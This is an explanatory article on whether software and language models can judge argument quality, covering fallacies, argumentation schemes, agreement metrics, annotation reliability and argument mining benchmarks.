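# Can machines judge the quality of arguments, and do their judgments change minds?

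## What it means to judge an argument and to score the judge

Argument evaluation means working out how well someone's reasons support their claim. Philosophers have studied it since Aristotle, and teachers, editors and courts do it daily. Since about 2010, computer scientists have built programs that do parts of this work. Some label fallacies in online comments, some check whether a conclusion follows from the reasons, and some rate one argument above another. We can ask of any such program whether its verdicts are right and what people do after seeing them.

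Whether a program judges arguments correctly and whether its judgments change minds are separate questions. A program that is always right could change nobody's opinion, since readers may ignore it or hold the claim on other grounds. If people trust a program, it could change many minds even while being wrong half the time. Even when a correct verdict changes someone's mind, the change may be deference, which means adopting the verdict because a machine gave it, without assessing the reasons.

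### Two arguments about the climate

Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, contrast a climate argument that cites a named climatologist with the same argument citing a talk-show host. Spelled out, with invented names, the pair might read:

> Human activity is the main cause of recent warming, because the climatologist Anna Lind says it is.

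> Human activity is the main cause of recent warming, because the talk-show host Max Hall says it is.

The claim about warming is the conclusion of both arguments. The report of what Lind or Hall says is the premise, the reason the arguer offers for the conclusion.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Neither argument is valid, because Hall and Lind could each be wrong. LibreTexts' *Evaluating Claims to Expertise*, a chapter in an open textbook, explains that no appeal to an expert is valid, since even the best experts make mistakes. It adds that many such appeals are still strong, and that they are stronger the better the expert is and the more experts agree. Lind's argument is therefore strong, even though it isn't valid.

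An argument is valid if its premises, were they true, would guarantee its conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. The argument is valid even though its premises are false. Logicians call an argument sound only if it is valid and its premises are true.

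Anyone can therefore make Hall's argument valid by adding a premise: "Whatever Max Hall says about the climate is true." The conclusion now follows, but the argument is as bad as before, because nobody has reason to believe the new premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* adds the same kind of premise to a real argument, that a weight-loss pill must work because the television personality Dr. Oz says so. Even soundness does not make an argument good. "Human activity is the main cause of recent warming, because recent warming is mainly due to human activity" is valid and has a true premise, but it gives a doubter no reason to accept the conclusion. This is begging the question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* notes that critics do not fault it for being invalid.

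Some philosophers would treat Lind's argument like Hall's and supply the premise "If Lind says this about the climate, it is true." Their view, called natural language deductivism, is that everyday arguments are valid once their unstated premises are added, so any doubt about the inference becomes doubt about a premise. Supporters argue that this exposes hidden assumptions and removes the need for several competing notions of "following from". Critics such as Ralph Johnson and David Godden find the model artificial and too restrictive to fit ordinary arguments. The dispute matters in practice for software because whether a program finds an argument valid depends on which unstated premises it adds. Two programs could therefore disagree about Hall's argument without either making a logical error.

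An argument's strength is how much its premises support a conclusion that they do not strictly prove. Johnson and Anthony Blair, who established informal logic as a field in the 1970s, proposed testing whether the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and sufficient to warrant it. Hall's premise may pass the first test, since he may well have said it. It does badly on the other two, because hosting a talk show gives him no special knowledge of the atmosphere.

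Persuasiveness is how far an argument actually moves an audience, and only observing an audience can establish it. Hall's argument may well do better than Lind's with Hall's regular viewers. Researchers do not always distinguish the two properties. One group that scored the "argument strength" of student essays defined it by how many readers the essay would persuade, so a dataset with "strength" in its name may record opinions about persuasiveness.

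An old definition of a fallacy, which the philosopher Charles Hamblin discussed in 1970, is an argument that seems valid but is not. Taken literally, this would make Lind's argument a fallacy whenever somebody mistook it for a proof, and it would exclude the argument that begs the question. A better definition, from the philosopher Douglas Walton's *Why Fallacies Appear to be Better Arguments Than They Are* (2010), is an argument that looks like a better one of its kind than it is. More exactly, a fallacy resembles a good argument of its kind but fails a test that such arguments must pass. Hall's and Lind's arguments are both invalid, but only Hall's is a fallacy in this sense.

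In fallacy datasets, "valid" often describes any argument without a fallacy. Logicians use the word much more strictly, so "non-fallacious" is the safer term. Judging an argument is also different from judging its conclusion. Hall's argument is bad, but its conclusion, that humans are warming the planet, is true. A reader would be wrong to reject that conclusion because a program flagged the argument.

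### Logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality

Computer scientists needed a list of what to rate, and most now start from one that Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, assembled from the older theories. It divides argument quality into three. Logical quality, or cogency, is about whether the premises justify the conclusion. Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness, is about whether the argumentation persuades its audience. Dialectical quality, or reasonableness, is about whether it helps people who disagree to resolve the issue. Each has parts:

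| Quality | Part | An argument has it when |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Local acceptability | it is rational to believe the premises |
| Logical | Local relevance | the premises count for or against the conclusion |
| Logical | Local sufficiency | the premises together make it rational to draw the conclusion |
| Rhetorical | Credibility | the presentation makes the author worthy of belief |
| Rhetorical | Emotional appeal | the emotions it stirs make the audience more open to it |
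| Rhetorical | Clarity | the language is correct, unambiguous and free of digression |
| Rhetorical | Appropriateness | the style suits the issue and supports credibility and emotion |
| Rhetorical | Arrangement | the issue, the arguments and the conclusion come in the right order |
| Dialectical | Global acceptability | the audience accepts both the arguments as worth considering and the way the author puts them |
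| Dialectical | Global relevance | it helps people towards a final conclusion on the issue |
| Dialectical | Global sufficiency | it answers the objections that the author could foresee |

The three main qualities and a rating for overall quality bring the total to fifteen scores per argument. The two climate arguments differ most in local sufficiency. They are equal in clarity and arrangement because their sentences differ only in the source they name. Their credibility depends on the audience. Neither has any global sufficiency because neither mentions an objection, which is typical. When three raters scored 304 short texts from debate websites on a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high), only one text got a 3 from most of the raters for answering foreseeable objections.

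The table omits strength because Wachsmuth and colleagues found its meaning in the literature unclear. In the sense of support for a conclusion, strength is closest to cogency. The "effectiveness" ratings reflect whether raters thought an argument would persuade its audience, and nobody measured whether it did. A program that reproduces those ratings perfectly predicts experts' guesses about persuasion, which may not match whether readers are persuaded.

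Later researchers have kept the division. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) had models judge logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality separately, with the parts as guidance. But the parts are general. They require the premises to be sufficient but don't specify what would be sufficient for an appeal to an expert, as opposed to an analogy or a prediction.

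### Argumentation schemes and critical questions

Walton's work supplies that detail. An argumentation scheme is a recurring pattern of everyday reasoning, such as argument from analogy or from expert opinion, and a catalogue that Walton published with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno in 2008 lists 96 of them. Each scheme comes with critical questions, the checks that an argument of that pattern must survive. The scheme for expert opinion, as Walton sets it out in *On a Razor's Edge* (2014), has two premises: a source is an expert in a subject that includes the claim, and the source asserts that the claim is true. The conclusion is that the claim is true. Six questions go with it:

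1. Expertise: how credible is the source as an expert?
2. Field: is the source an expert in the field to which the claim belongs?
3. Opinion: what did the source assert that implies the claim?
4. Trustworthiness: is the source personally reliable?
5. Consistency: does the claim agree with what other experts assert?
6. Backup evidence: does the source's assertion rest on evidence?

Hall fails the first question. An early version of the list, from 1989, included a check on whether the arguer had picked the source for being popular or famous. Other arguments fail at later questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a student essay that cites Einstein against stockpiling nuclear weapons. The argument is weak on the field question because Einstein was a great physicist but the essay's claim concerns politics and military strategy. It is also weak on the consistency question, since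 other experts on military matters disagreed.

Asking any of four questions (expertise, field, opinion and backup evidence) suspends the argument until the arguer gives a proper answer. The other two put the burden on the critic, who has to produce evidence that Lind is dishonest or that other climatologists contradict her before her argument falls. An argument that has survived some of its questions stands for the time being, and it gains strength as its defender answers more of them. Philosophers call such arguments defeasible, meaning that it is reasonable to accept the conclusion now and withdraw it later if new information comes in.

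Schemes also help explain why fallacies work. People under time pressure rely on shortcuts, and Walton states one as "If it is an expert opinion, defer to it." This shortcut often gives the right result, but it skips every critical question, so a confident public figure with no expertise can trigger it as easily as a scientist can.

Not everyone thinks Lind's argument is good. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi argued in 2013 that appeals to expert opinion are weak in general, citing evidence that experts' judgments are only slightly more accurate than chance. Walton replies that Mizrahi considers only the simplest form of the scheme, "an expert says it, therefore it is so", and ignores the premises that the critical questions add. Walton's reply seems right for Lind, because many other experts and a large body of evidence support Lind's claim. The reply is weaker where a field has a poor record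 and its experts share the same errors, because a claim can then pass the consistency question by agreeing with other experts and still be wrong.

Several patterns of argument that textbooks used to condemn outright can be reasonable under the same analysis. In a Danish television debate on separating church and state, one speaker told the audience to ignore an opponent who wanted the separation "for his own personal sake". This attacks the person and not the argument, which is the classic form of the ad hominem fallacy. But it also alleges a conflict of interest, which is fair to raise if the allegation has some basis.

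For a machine, recognizing the scheme is easier than checking the facts the argument depends on, because phrases such as "the climatologist says" signal the scheme. Checking whether the person is a climatologist and whether the field agrees requires information from outside the sentence. Singh and colleagues built a test of whether detectors do more than recognize such phrases.

### The machines

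The term "machine judge" covers two sorts of program. A trained classifier learns from examples that people have already labelled. Singh and colleagues trained a small language-processing model called ModernBERT on a collection of news comments until it could sort a new comment into one of eight fallacy types or "none". A classifier can give only the answers in its training labels. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, needs no such training for the task. A researcher writes an instruction that defines what to judge and reads the reply. The instruction may stand alone (zero-shot), include a few solved examples (few-shot), or tell the model to reason through intermediate steps first (chain-of-thought). The replies in *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of argument tasks for language models, include ratings (such as low, medium or high), choices between two arguments, and lists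 of scores for many arguments at once.

### Precision, recall and the false-positive rate

All the usual scores for a machine judge compare its verdicts with a reference, most often human verdicts, which are themselves noisy. These scores are evidence of whether the judge is right, but they don't measure its effect on readers.

Suppose a fallacy detector reads 100 arguments, of which 20 are fallacious, with these results:

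| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 fallacious arguments | 16 | 4 |
| 80 non-fallacious arguments | 8 | 72 |

Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is 88%, but a detector that never flagged anything would reach 80%. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 16 of 24, or 67%. Recall, the share of real fallacies that the detector catches, is 16 of 20, or 80%. F1 combines precision and recall as twice their product divided by their sum, which gives 0.73. It is low whenever either is low. With several fallacy types, researchers often compute F1 for each type and take the plain average, called macro-F1, so that a rare fallacy counts as much as a common one.

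The false-positive rate is the share of non-fallacious arguments that the detector wrongly flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. People easily confuse it with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 33% in the same table. The difference grows when fallacies are rare. If only 50 of 1,000 arguments are fallacious, the same detector correctly flags 40 of them and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. Precision drops to 30% although recall and the false-positive rate are unchanged, so a writer with mostly sound arguments would find that about 70% of the flags were wrong.

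### Correlation

When the judge gives scores instead of labels, researchers report a correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfect agreement in pattern). Suppose people rate five arguments 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a machine rates the same five 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5. Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, and Spearman's, which uses only their rank order, are both 0.8. Kendall's is the share of pairs of arguments that the machine puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Here 8 of the 10 pairs are right and 2 are wrong, which gives 0.6. Values of different kinds are therefore not comparable. If the machine had answered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, both rank measures would be 1 and Pearson's would be 0.89. A machine that answered 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 would score 1 on all three measures, even though it rated every argument two points higher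 than people did.

Some judges only pick the better of two arguments. To turn these choices into scores, Ocampo and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each argument a positive number γ (gamma) so that the probability of argument *i* beating argument *j* is γ*ᵢ* / (γ*ᵢ* + γ*ⱼ*). An argument with a γ of 3 should beat one with a γ of 1 three times in four. The scores are the values of γ that best fit all the recorded choices, and they can be used to calculate correlations.

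Correlations also show how far raters distinguish the three kinds of quality. For the debate texts that Wachsmuth and colleagues collected, cogency correlated with effectiveness at 0.81 and with reasonableness at 0.78. Cogent arguments may really be more persuasive, or raters who like an argument may mark it up on everything. The correlations fit both explanations, so a machine's high score on "logic" may partly reflect a general impression of good writing. Emotional appeal correlated with effectiveness at only 0.31, but 235 of the 304 texts had the middle score for emotional appeal, and so little variation limits how strongly it could correlate with anything.

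### Cohen's kappa

Two raters labelling arguments will agree on some of them by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two raters each call 70% of arguments good and agree on 80% of them. If they labelled at random in those proportions, both would say "good" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of arguments and both "bad" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would agree on 58%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. One of the raters can be a machine. Ocampo and colleagues call a kappa of 0.49 between their best model and human raters "moderate".

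Kappa is misleading when nearly everything falls under one label. If two raters each call 95% of arguments good and agree on 92%, they would agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is only 0.16. Singh and colleagues had this problem when they asked people to check a set of arguments that were almost all non-fallacious, and they reported a related measure, Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided labels. Another related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, can handle more than two raters and ordered scales such as 1 to 3, where a disagreement between 1 and 3 should count more than one between 1 and 2.

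## Collecting human ratings to test the machine against

Before anyone can score a machine judge, people have to judge the same arguments, and they often disagree. One of the debate texts that Wachsmuth and colleagues collected calls for a ban on plastic water bottles except in emergencies such as Hurricane Katrina. Three experts rated its effectiveness on a scale of 1 to 3, and each gave it a different score. Wachsmuth and colleagues recorded a 2 in such cases, so a machine that answered 3 would count as wrong even though one expert also gave it a 3.

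The value of human judgments as a reference depends on whom researchers ask, whether they ask for scores or choices, how many people judge each argument, and how researchers handle disagreement.

### Experts, students and crowd workers

Most researchers recruit either colleagues and students or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks on websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Crowd workers are cheaper and easier to find than experts who know the theory, but they may never have thought about what makes a premise sufficient. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 103 datasets and found that 39 relied on in-house annotators, 27 on crowd workers and 5 on both. The in-house annotators were highly educated and often worked in language technology or a related field. For 45 datasets, the creators gave no information about their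 annotators. A machine that matches the human ratings in a dataset may therefore match the judgment of only a few computer science students.

Students and crowd workers later rated the debate texts too, so three groups have judged the same 304 arguments. Romberg and colleagues measured agreement on overall quality within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa. Experts agreed more than the other groups did, but their agreement was still low. Alpha was 0.44 among the three experts, 0.23 among the students and 0.14 among the crowd workers. In a second collection, GAQCorpus, it was 0.25 among experts and 0.17 among crowd workers.

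Even 0.44 came only after a trial on 20 comments, in which seven of the researchers reached an alpha of at most 0.22 on any quality. They discussed the results and rewrote the instructions before three experts rated the full set. Wachsmuth and colleagues then reported alpha for whichever two of the three agreed most, which ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. At least two of the three experts gave the same score in 87.5% to 98% of cases, depending on the quality, but three people picking at random from three scores would do so 78% of the time.

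### Scores and pairwise choices

Gienapp, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality*, give two reasons to distrust scores. Raters may not see the step from "low" to "medium" as equal to the step from "medium" to "high", but anyone who averages the scores assumes they do. And a layperson who sees one argument at a time has little idea what "medium" means. Asking raters to choose the better of two arguments avoids both problems.

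Rating arguments one at a time and comparing them in pairs give similar results when the arguments differ greatly in quality. For *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), crowd workers did both, rating about 6,300 arguments and comparing about 14,000 pairs. When two arguments had very different scores, the workers usually preferred the one with the higher score. Comparisons cost more, so it makes sense to save them for pairs with similar scores.

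A rater who scores 64 arguments one at a time makes 64 judgments, but comparing every pair would take 2,016. Researchers therefore collect choices for only some of the pairs and use a statistical model to estimate the rest.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Recall that if the Bradley–Terry model gives arguments A and B the numbers *a* and *b*, then

P(A beats B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose raters compare A with B twelve times and A wins 8, then compare B with C twelve times and B wins 9. A beats B twice as often as it loses, so *a* must be twice *b*. B beats C three times as often as it loses, so *b* must be three times *c*. Only the ratios matter, so we can set *c* to 1, which makes *b* 3 and *a* 6 and ranks the arguments A, B, C. The model predicts that A would beat C with probability 6/7, or 86%, although nobody has compared them.

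Now suppose that raters compare A with C twelve times, and A wins only 6. No three numbers fit all the results exactly, so the software looks for the numbers that make the recorded choices most probable. With these numbers, each argument's expected wins equal its actual wins. Here they are about 1.8 for A, 1.6 for B and 1 for C. The order is the same, but A is now only slightly ahead of B.

An argument that wins every comparison has no best-fitting score, because a higher score always fits its record better. Gienapp and colleagues solve this by adding an imaginary opponent that wins once and loses once against every argument. They also let raters declare a tie, which the model treats as more likely the closer the two arguments' scores are.

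The model places all arguments on a single scale, but people's choices might run in a circle. They might prefer A to B for its evidence, B to C for its clarity, and C to A because it is more moving. The model would then give all three similar scores, and a reader of the ranking couldn't tell them from three equally good arguments. Asking raters about one quality at a time makes such circles less likely.

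### Webis-ArgQuality-20

Gienapp and colleagues used this method to build Webis-ArgQuality-20, a dataset of 1,271 arguments on 20 topics. They took 1,610 texts from debate websites, and crowd workers voted out 339 that contained no argument. Other workers then compared 13,952 pairs of arguments on the same topic, choosing which text has "the better logical structure", which has "the better style of speech", and which "would be more useful in a debate". Laypeople can answer these questions without training, but the questions are less precise than the definitions they are based on. For example, a text can have a clear logical structure and still give far too little support for its conclusion.

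To choose the pairs, the researchers divided each topic's arguments into eight groups arranged in a ring. They paired each argument with every other argument in its own group and in the two neighbouring groups. This produced about a third of the possible pairs, and the comparisons cost about $805 in total. Webis (2020), the research group that hosts the dataset, publishes the individual choices as well as the scores, so others can fit their own model.

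Only one worker judged each pair on each quality. Gienapp and colleagues had tested this design on an older dataset in which five workers had judged every pair, giving 2,480 judgments for each topic of 32 arguments. They fitted the model to a sample of the judgments and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking from all of them. With 368 judgments per topic, one judgment per pair gave a correlation of 0.92, and two judgments on half as many pairs gave 0.91. With 176 judgments, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.78. Paying for judgments of new pairs therefore worked slightly better than paying for second judgments of the same pairs. All these correlations are somewhat inflated because the full ranking included the sampled judgments.

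The drawback of this small gain is that nobody can compute how often two workers would have agreed, because each pair received only one judgment. Ocampo and colleagues point out that the only quality control was requiring workers to have an approval rate of at least 95% on the platform. Such a rate means that earlier customers accepted a worker's output, which is weak evidence that the worker can judge arguments.

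Anyone with the raw choices could partly remedy this by splitting them at random into two halves, fitting the model to each half and correlating the two sets of scores. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019) reports a similar check on another dataset, in which scores computed from two separate sets of ratings correlated well. Such checks test whether the final scores are stable, which matters more for a ranking than whether two people agree on a single pair.

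### The human ceiling

No machine can correlate perfectly with noisy ratings. To find out how well a perfect judge would do, treat each rating as *T* + *E*. *T* is the score that an argument would get if we averaged over endlessly many raters, and *E* is one rater's random error. Assume that errors are unrelated to *T* and to each other, and that all raters are equally noisy. The reliability of the ratings, *r*, is the share of their variance that comes from *T*:

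*r* = Var(*T*) / (Var(*T*) + Var(*E*))

Two raters' scores have only *T* in common, so the correlation between them is also *r*. Researchers can therefore estimate reliability without observing *T*.

A perfect judge would report *T* itself. Its correlation with one rater is their covariance, Var(*T*), divided by the product of their standard deviations:

Var(*T*) / (SD(*T*) × SD(*T* + *E*)) = SD(*T*) / SD(*T* + *E*) = √*r*

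If raters correlate at 0.4, the ceiling against one rater is √0.4, or about 0.63.

Averaging several raters raises the ceiling because their errors partly cancel. If a rating has a total variance of 1, with 0.4 from *T* and 0.6 from error, the mean of five raters has an error variance of 0.6 / 5 = 0.12. Its reliability is therefore 0.4 / 0.52, or 0.77, and the ceiling is √0.77, or about 0.88. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of *k* raters as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

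A perfect judge would score much higher than a typical person. In the same example, a sixth rater would correlate with the mean of the other five at only 0.4 / √0.52, or about 0.55. A machine that reached 0.6 would beat that rater but fall well short of the perfect judge's 0.88. A paper could truthfully report either comparison, but the two would give readers very different impressions.

We can estimate ceilings for the debate texts by using the alphas from Romberg and colleagues as reliabilities. These estimates are rough because alpha falls when one rater is consistently harsher than another, but a correlation does not.

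| Raters | Alpha, overall quality | Ceiling against one rater | Against the mean of three | Against the mean of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Students | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Crowd workers | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 |

Each debate text has three expert ratings and ten crowd ratings, so the ceilings that apply are 0.84 for the experts and 0.79 for the crowd. The crowd workers are less consistent than the experts, but having more of them per text makes up for most of the difference.

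The Bradley–Terry model also limits how often a judge can match raters' single choices. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, raters prefer A three times in four, so even a judge that always picks the better argument will match only 75% of their choices. Without a second rater per pair, it is therefore hard to tell how close the best language model's kappa of 0.49 on Webis-ArgQuality-20 is to the maximum possible.

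A high ceiling doesn't show that the ratings measure quality. Averaging removes only errors that raters make independently, so any bias they share remains in *T*. In Webis-ArgQuality-20, longer texts got higher scores on all three qualities, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.65. Gienapp and colleagues think longer texts mostly deserve their higher scores, since very short texts rarely contain both a claim and a justification. Among texts of more than 100 words, the correlations fall to between 0.28 and 0.37. But if some workers simply preferred longer texts, a machine that gave longer texts higher scores would get credit for matching that bias.

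### Is disagreement error?

The ceiling calculation treats every difference between raters as noise. Many dataset creators do the same when they publish only a majority vote or an average. Romberg and colleagues found individual labels for just 24 of the 103 datasets. For three datasets, the creators had excluded annotators for disagreeing with their peers, which raises measured agreement whatever caused the disagreement.

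Romberg and colleagues argue that people can reasonably hold different standards for a good argument, and that a majority vote can erase a minority's standard. Their best evidence comes from comparing experts with students. If the two groups differed only by random error, the formulas above imply that the experts' mean ratings of overall quality should correlate with the mean of ten students' ratings at about 0.7. Romberg and colleagues found almost no relationship. They calculated that a machine that perfectly reproduced the students' mean ratings would still differ from the experts' by an average of 0.69 points on a scale from 1 to 3. Random error can't explain this disagreement, but different standards could, as could different training or a different understanding of the instructions.

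*Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025) describes Faina, a dataset of 1,440 Italian Twitter posts about migration, climate change and public health, whose creators tried to separate error from real disagreement. Two experts marked every passage that they thought contained one of 20 types of fallacy. They worked in five rounds and discussed their differences after each one. They corrected mistakes and lapses of attention, but kept both sets of labels where they still read a post differently. The work took about 380 hours and produced 11,064 marked passages. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) follows a similar rule for expert ratings of philosophical arguments. Raters may add a new rating after a discussion, but the original always stays in the data.

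One post in Faina reads, in translation, "American study: mutation spreads four times faster, but", followed by an emoji and "are needed". Both experts marked "American study" as a vague appeal to authority. The first also marked the rest of the post as a claim without support, and the ending as a hasty generalization. The second otherwise marked only the ending, as an attempt to cast doubt. The post is so compressed that either reading is defensible.

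Faina contains evidence for both views. Discussion raised agreement, especially in the early rounds, so some of the disagreement was error. But even after discussion, the experts scored only 0.62 for where the fallacies were and 0.54 when the type had to match as well, on a measure designed for overlapping passages where 1 is perfect agreement. The level they reached after discussion hardly changed from the first round to the last. One expert also marked 536 passages as vague, while the other marked 802. Random slips would not produce such a lopsided count. A lower threshold for "vague" would, but the expert may not have chosen that threshold deliberately. Asking both experts to label the same posts again months later would help separate real standards from slips, because only the standards should reappear.

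If disagreement between raters is error, a reliable machine is one that comes close to the ceiling against the average of many raters, and its differences from any single rater don't matter. If raters have different standards, a machine can be reliable for one group and unreliable for another, so a claim of reliability has to specify the group. In that case the ceiling isn't a strict limit either, because a machine trained on one annotator's labels could learn that person's habits and correlate with their labels at more than 0.63, while doing worse against everybody else's.

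In some tests, a model's score depends on which of Faina's two expert annotators it is compared with. Ramponi and colleagues trained a model to predict each expert's labels separately, and its F1 for the fallacy types in a post was 0.41 for one expert and 0.48 for the other. The language model Llama 3, which gave one answer for both, had an F1 of 0.22 against each, so it was too inaccurate for the choice of expert to matter.

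A competition called FadeIT now uses Faina to compare fallacy detectors. Ramponi and Tonelli (2026), in *FadeIT at EVALITA 2026*, treat the two experts' labels as equally correct, score each system against both and average the results. Six teams entered systems for naming the fallacy types in a post, and the best system reached an F1 of 0.56. No system could reach a perfect 1, because a single answer can't match two different sets of labels. For the post about the American study, the first expert gave four labels and the second gave three, with two in common. The best possible answer names all five types that either expert named. Its F1 is 0.89 against the first expert and 0.75 against the second, for an average of 0.82. Naming only the two types that both experts named would score 0.73. On posts like this one, the scoring rewards a detector for flagging whatever at least one expert would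 flag, so it poorly suits readers who want few false alarms.

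## Finding the claims and reasons in ordinary text

The raters for these datasets mostly judged texts that researchers had already selected as arguments. Online comments are messier. People mix reasons with complaints, repeat views they reject, and leave out whatever they expect readers to know. Before a judge can test whether a conclusion follows, or whether the premises are sufficient, someone has to identify the conclusion and the premises.

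Argument mining is the automatic extraction of claims, reasons and the links between them from ordinary text. This invented comment is short, but it needs all four steps of the process:

> They want to close Mill Lane to cars. Here we go again. They should leave it open. When they closed the High Street, my sister's bakery lost a third of its customers. Some people say it'll clean up the air, but hardly anyone drives there.

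### From a comment to an argument

A program first separates the argumentative passages from the rest. Here it should drop the first two sentences, which give background and express annoyance, and split the last one, which makes two points. It then labels each piece as a claim or a premise, and links the pieces as support or attack:

| | Piece | Role | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | They should leave Mill Lane open | conclusion | |
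| 2 | The bakery lost a third of its customers when the High Street closed to cars | premise | supports 1 |
| 3 | Closing Mill Lane will clean up the air | opponents' claim | attacks 1 |
| 4 | Hardly anyone drives down Mill Lane | premise | attacks 3 |

Recognizing an argument is easier than finding exactly where the relevant text begins and ends. In *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* (2026), the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored a macro-F1 of 0.81 at telling arguments from other text but only 0.59 at extracting the exact passages that gave an argument its context.

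Separating claims from premises is hard even for people. In *Swiss4Arg*, Conrad, Rezkellah and colleagues (2026) had twelve students, three for each of Switzerland's four languages, label the arguments in Swiss voting brochures. All twelve agreed on only about 30% of the segments, and they mostly disagreed about whether a segment was a claim or a premise. Many statements are both. If the commenter had added "so closing Mill Lane would hurt its shops", that would be a conclusion from the bakery's losses and a premise for leaving the road open.

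GPT-5.4, working only from definitions, labelled more than a quarter of the premises in the brochures as claims and scored a macro-F1 of 0.56. SwissBERT, a small model that Conrad and colleagues trained on the students' labels, scored 0.86. A wrong label does little harm if the links between statements are right, because the links show which statements support which.

*Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations* (Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues, 2026) tested programs on BBC debates, Reddit threads and a collaborative mystery game, and found that linking the points held the results back most. In the Reddit threads, about a quarter of the links joined points at least three sentences apart. Even a link between neighbouring points can be easy to miss. Point 4 in the table also weakens point 2, because if hardly anyone drives down Mill Lane, its shops have few driving customers to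 lose. A program that gives each point a single target would miss this second link.

### Unstated premises

The last step is to supply unstated premises, such as "If Lind says this about the climate, it is true" in the climate example. Such premises are common. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, had software reconstruct 3,175 arguments from debate handbooks, newspapers and language models. On average, about 41% of an argument's premises were unstated.

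The commenter never explains what the bakery's losses on the High Street have to do with Mill Lane. At least two premises could fill the gap:

- **A general rule:** Closing a street to cars drives customers away from its shops.
- **A comparison:** Mill Lane is like the High Street in the ways that matter to shops.

If a program adds the general rule as a premise, the comment draws a conclusion about all streets from one bakery, and a fallacy detector should flag a hasty generalization. If it adds the comparison, the comment is an argument from analogy, which can be reasonable. The argument's strength then depends on how similar the two streets are, and the remark about traffic suggests they may differ. The commenter's words fit both readings, so the verdict depends on which premise the program adds, as it did with Hall's argument.

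One way to choose is the principle of charity, which favours the better argument when the text is ambiguous. *ReviewScore* (2025), which describes a system for checking peer reviews, includes an instruction to "prefer the strongest sensible reading of ambiguous passages" while keeping the author's intended meaning. Here, the principle favours the comparison. But a charitable reading can hide a real mistake, since some people who write such comments do believe the general rule.

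Adding premises can make an argument more coherent while taking it further from what its author meant. In *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, Feng and Hunter (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3.2 the premise that landfills smell and the claim that they are a bad way to handle trash. When they asked for one missing premise, the model produced the premise that odor is a negative environmental impact. When they asked for six steps, it produced a chain that led through harmful gases and air pollution to human health, which the argument's author hadn't mentioned.

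Feng and Hunter then translated the sentences into formal logic and used software to determine whether each claim followed from its premise, contradicted it or was unrelated. Accuracy rose from 43% with no added premises to 55.5% with four steps of the chain, compared with 33% for guessing. But they had given the model advance information about whether the claim should follow or conflict. A program analyzing a new comment wouldn't have that information, so the gain probably overstates how much added premises would help in practice.

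### A system for the whole task

*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends a language model a separate instruction for each step. The model lists the argumentative pieces, merges those that repeat each other, and rewrites them so that each makes sense alone. It picks the main conclusion and looks for the pieces that support or attack it, then for the pieces that support or attack those, and so on. In later steps, the model supplies unstated premises and checks whether each attack targets a statement or an inference. For example, "The sprinkler ran overnight" attacks the inference from a wet lawn to rain without disputing that the lawn is wet.

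The researchers tested the system on 42 short arguments from a textbook whose author had diagrammed them:

| Step | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the pieces | F1 | 0.76 |
| Identifying the main conclusion | accuracy | 92.5% |
| Linking premises to conclusions | accuracy | 80.6% |
| Supplying unstated premises | mean human rating, 1 to 3 | 2.86 |

These results are good, but the conditions were favourable. The texts averaged only 332 characters, and the figure for links excludes arguments where the system and the textbook shared fewer than two pieces. The system couldn't handle unstated conclusions, which is a serious limitation for online comments. Its output also varied considerably from run to run.

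One of the textbook arguments is that God must inspire beavers, because they build dams that took humans centuries to master. The system added the premise that divine inspiration is the correct explanation for any complex animal behaviour without a natural or cultural cause. Most critics would attack that premise, so stating it makes this argument easier to judge. The system also listed a second premise with nearly the same meaning, which could make the argument look better supported than it is.

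The system did much worse on student essays. Its F1 was 0.33 for finding the pieces and close to zero for links. Pirozelli and colleagues blame the scoring, which required exactly the same boundaries as the human annotators had chosen. This explains much of the low score for pieces, which rises to about 0.82 if a rough match is enough. But the system also has trouble linking points in longer texts, since its F1 for links was only 0.23 even when they gave it the correct pieces.

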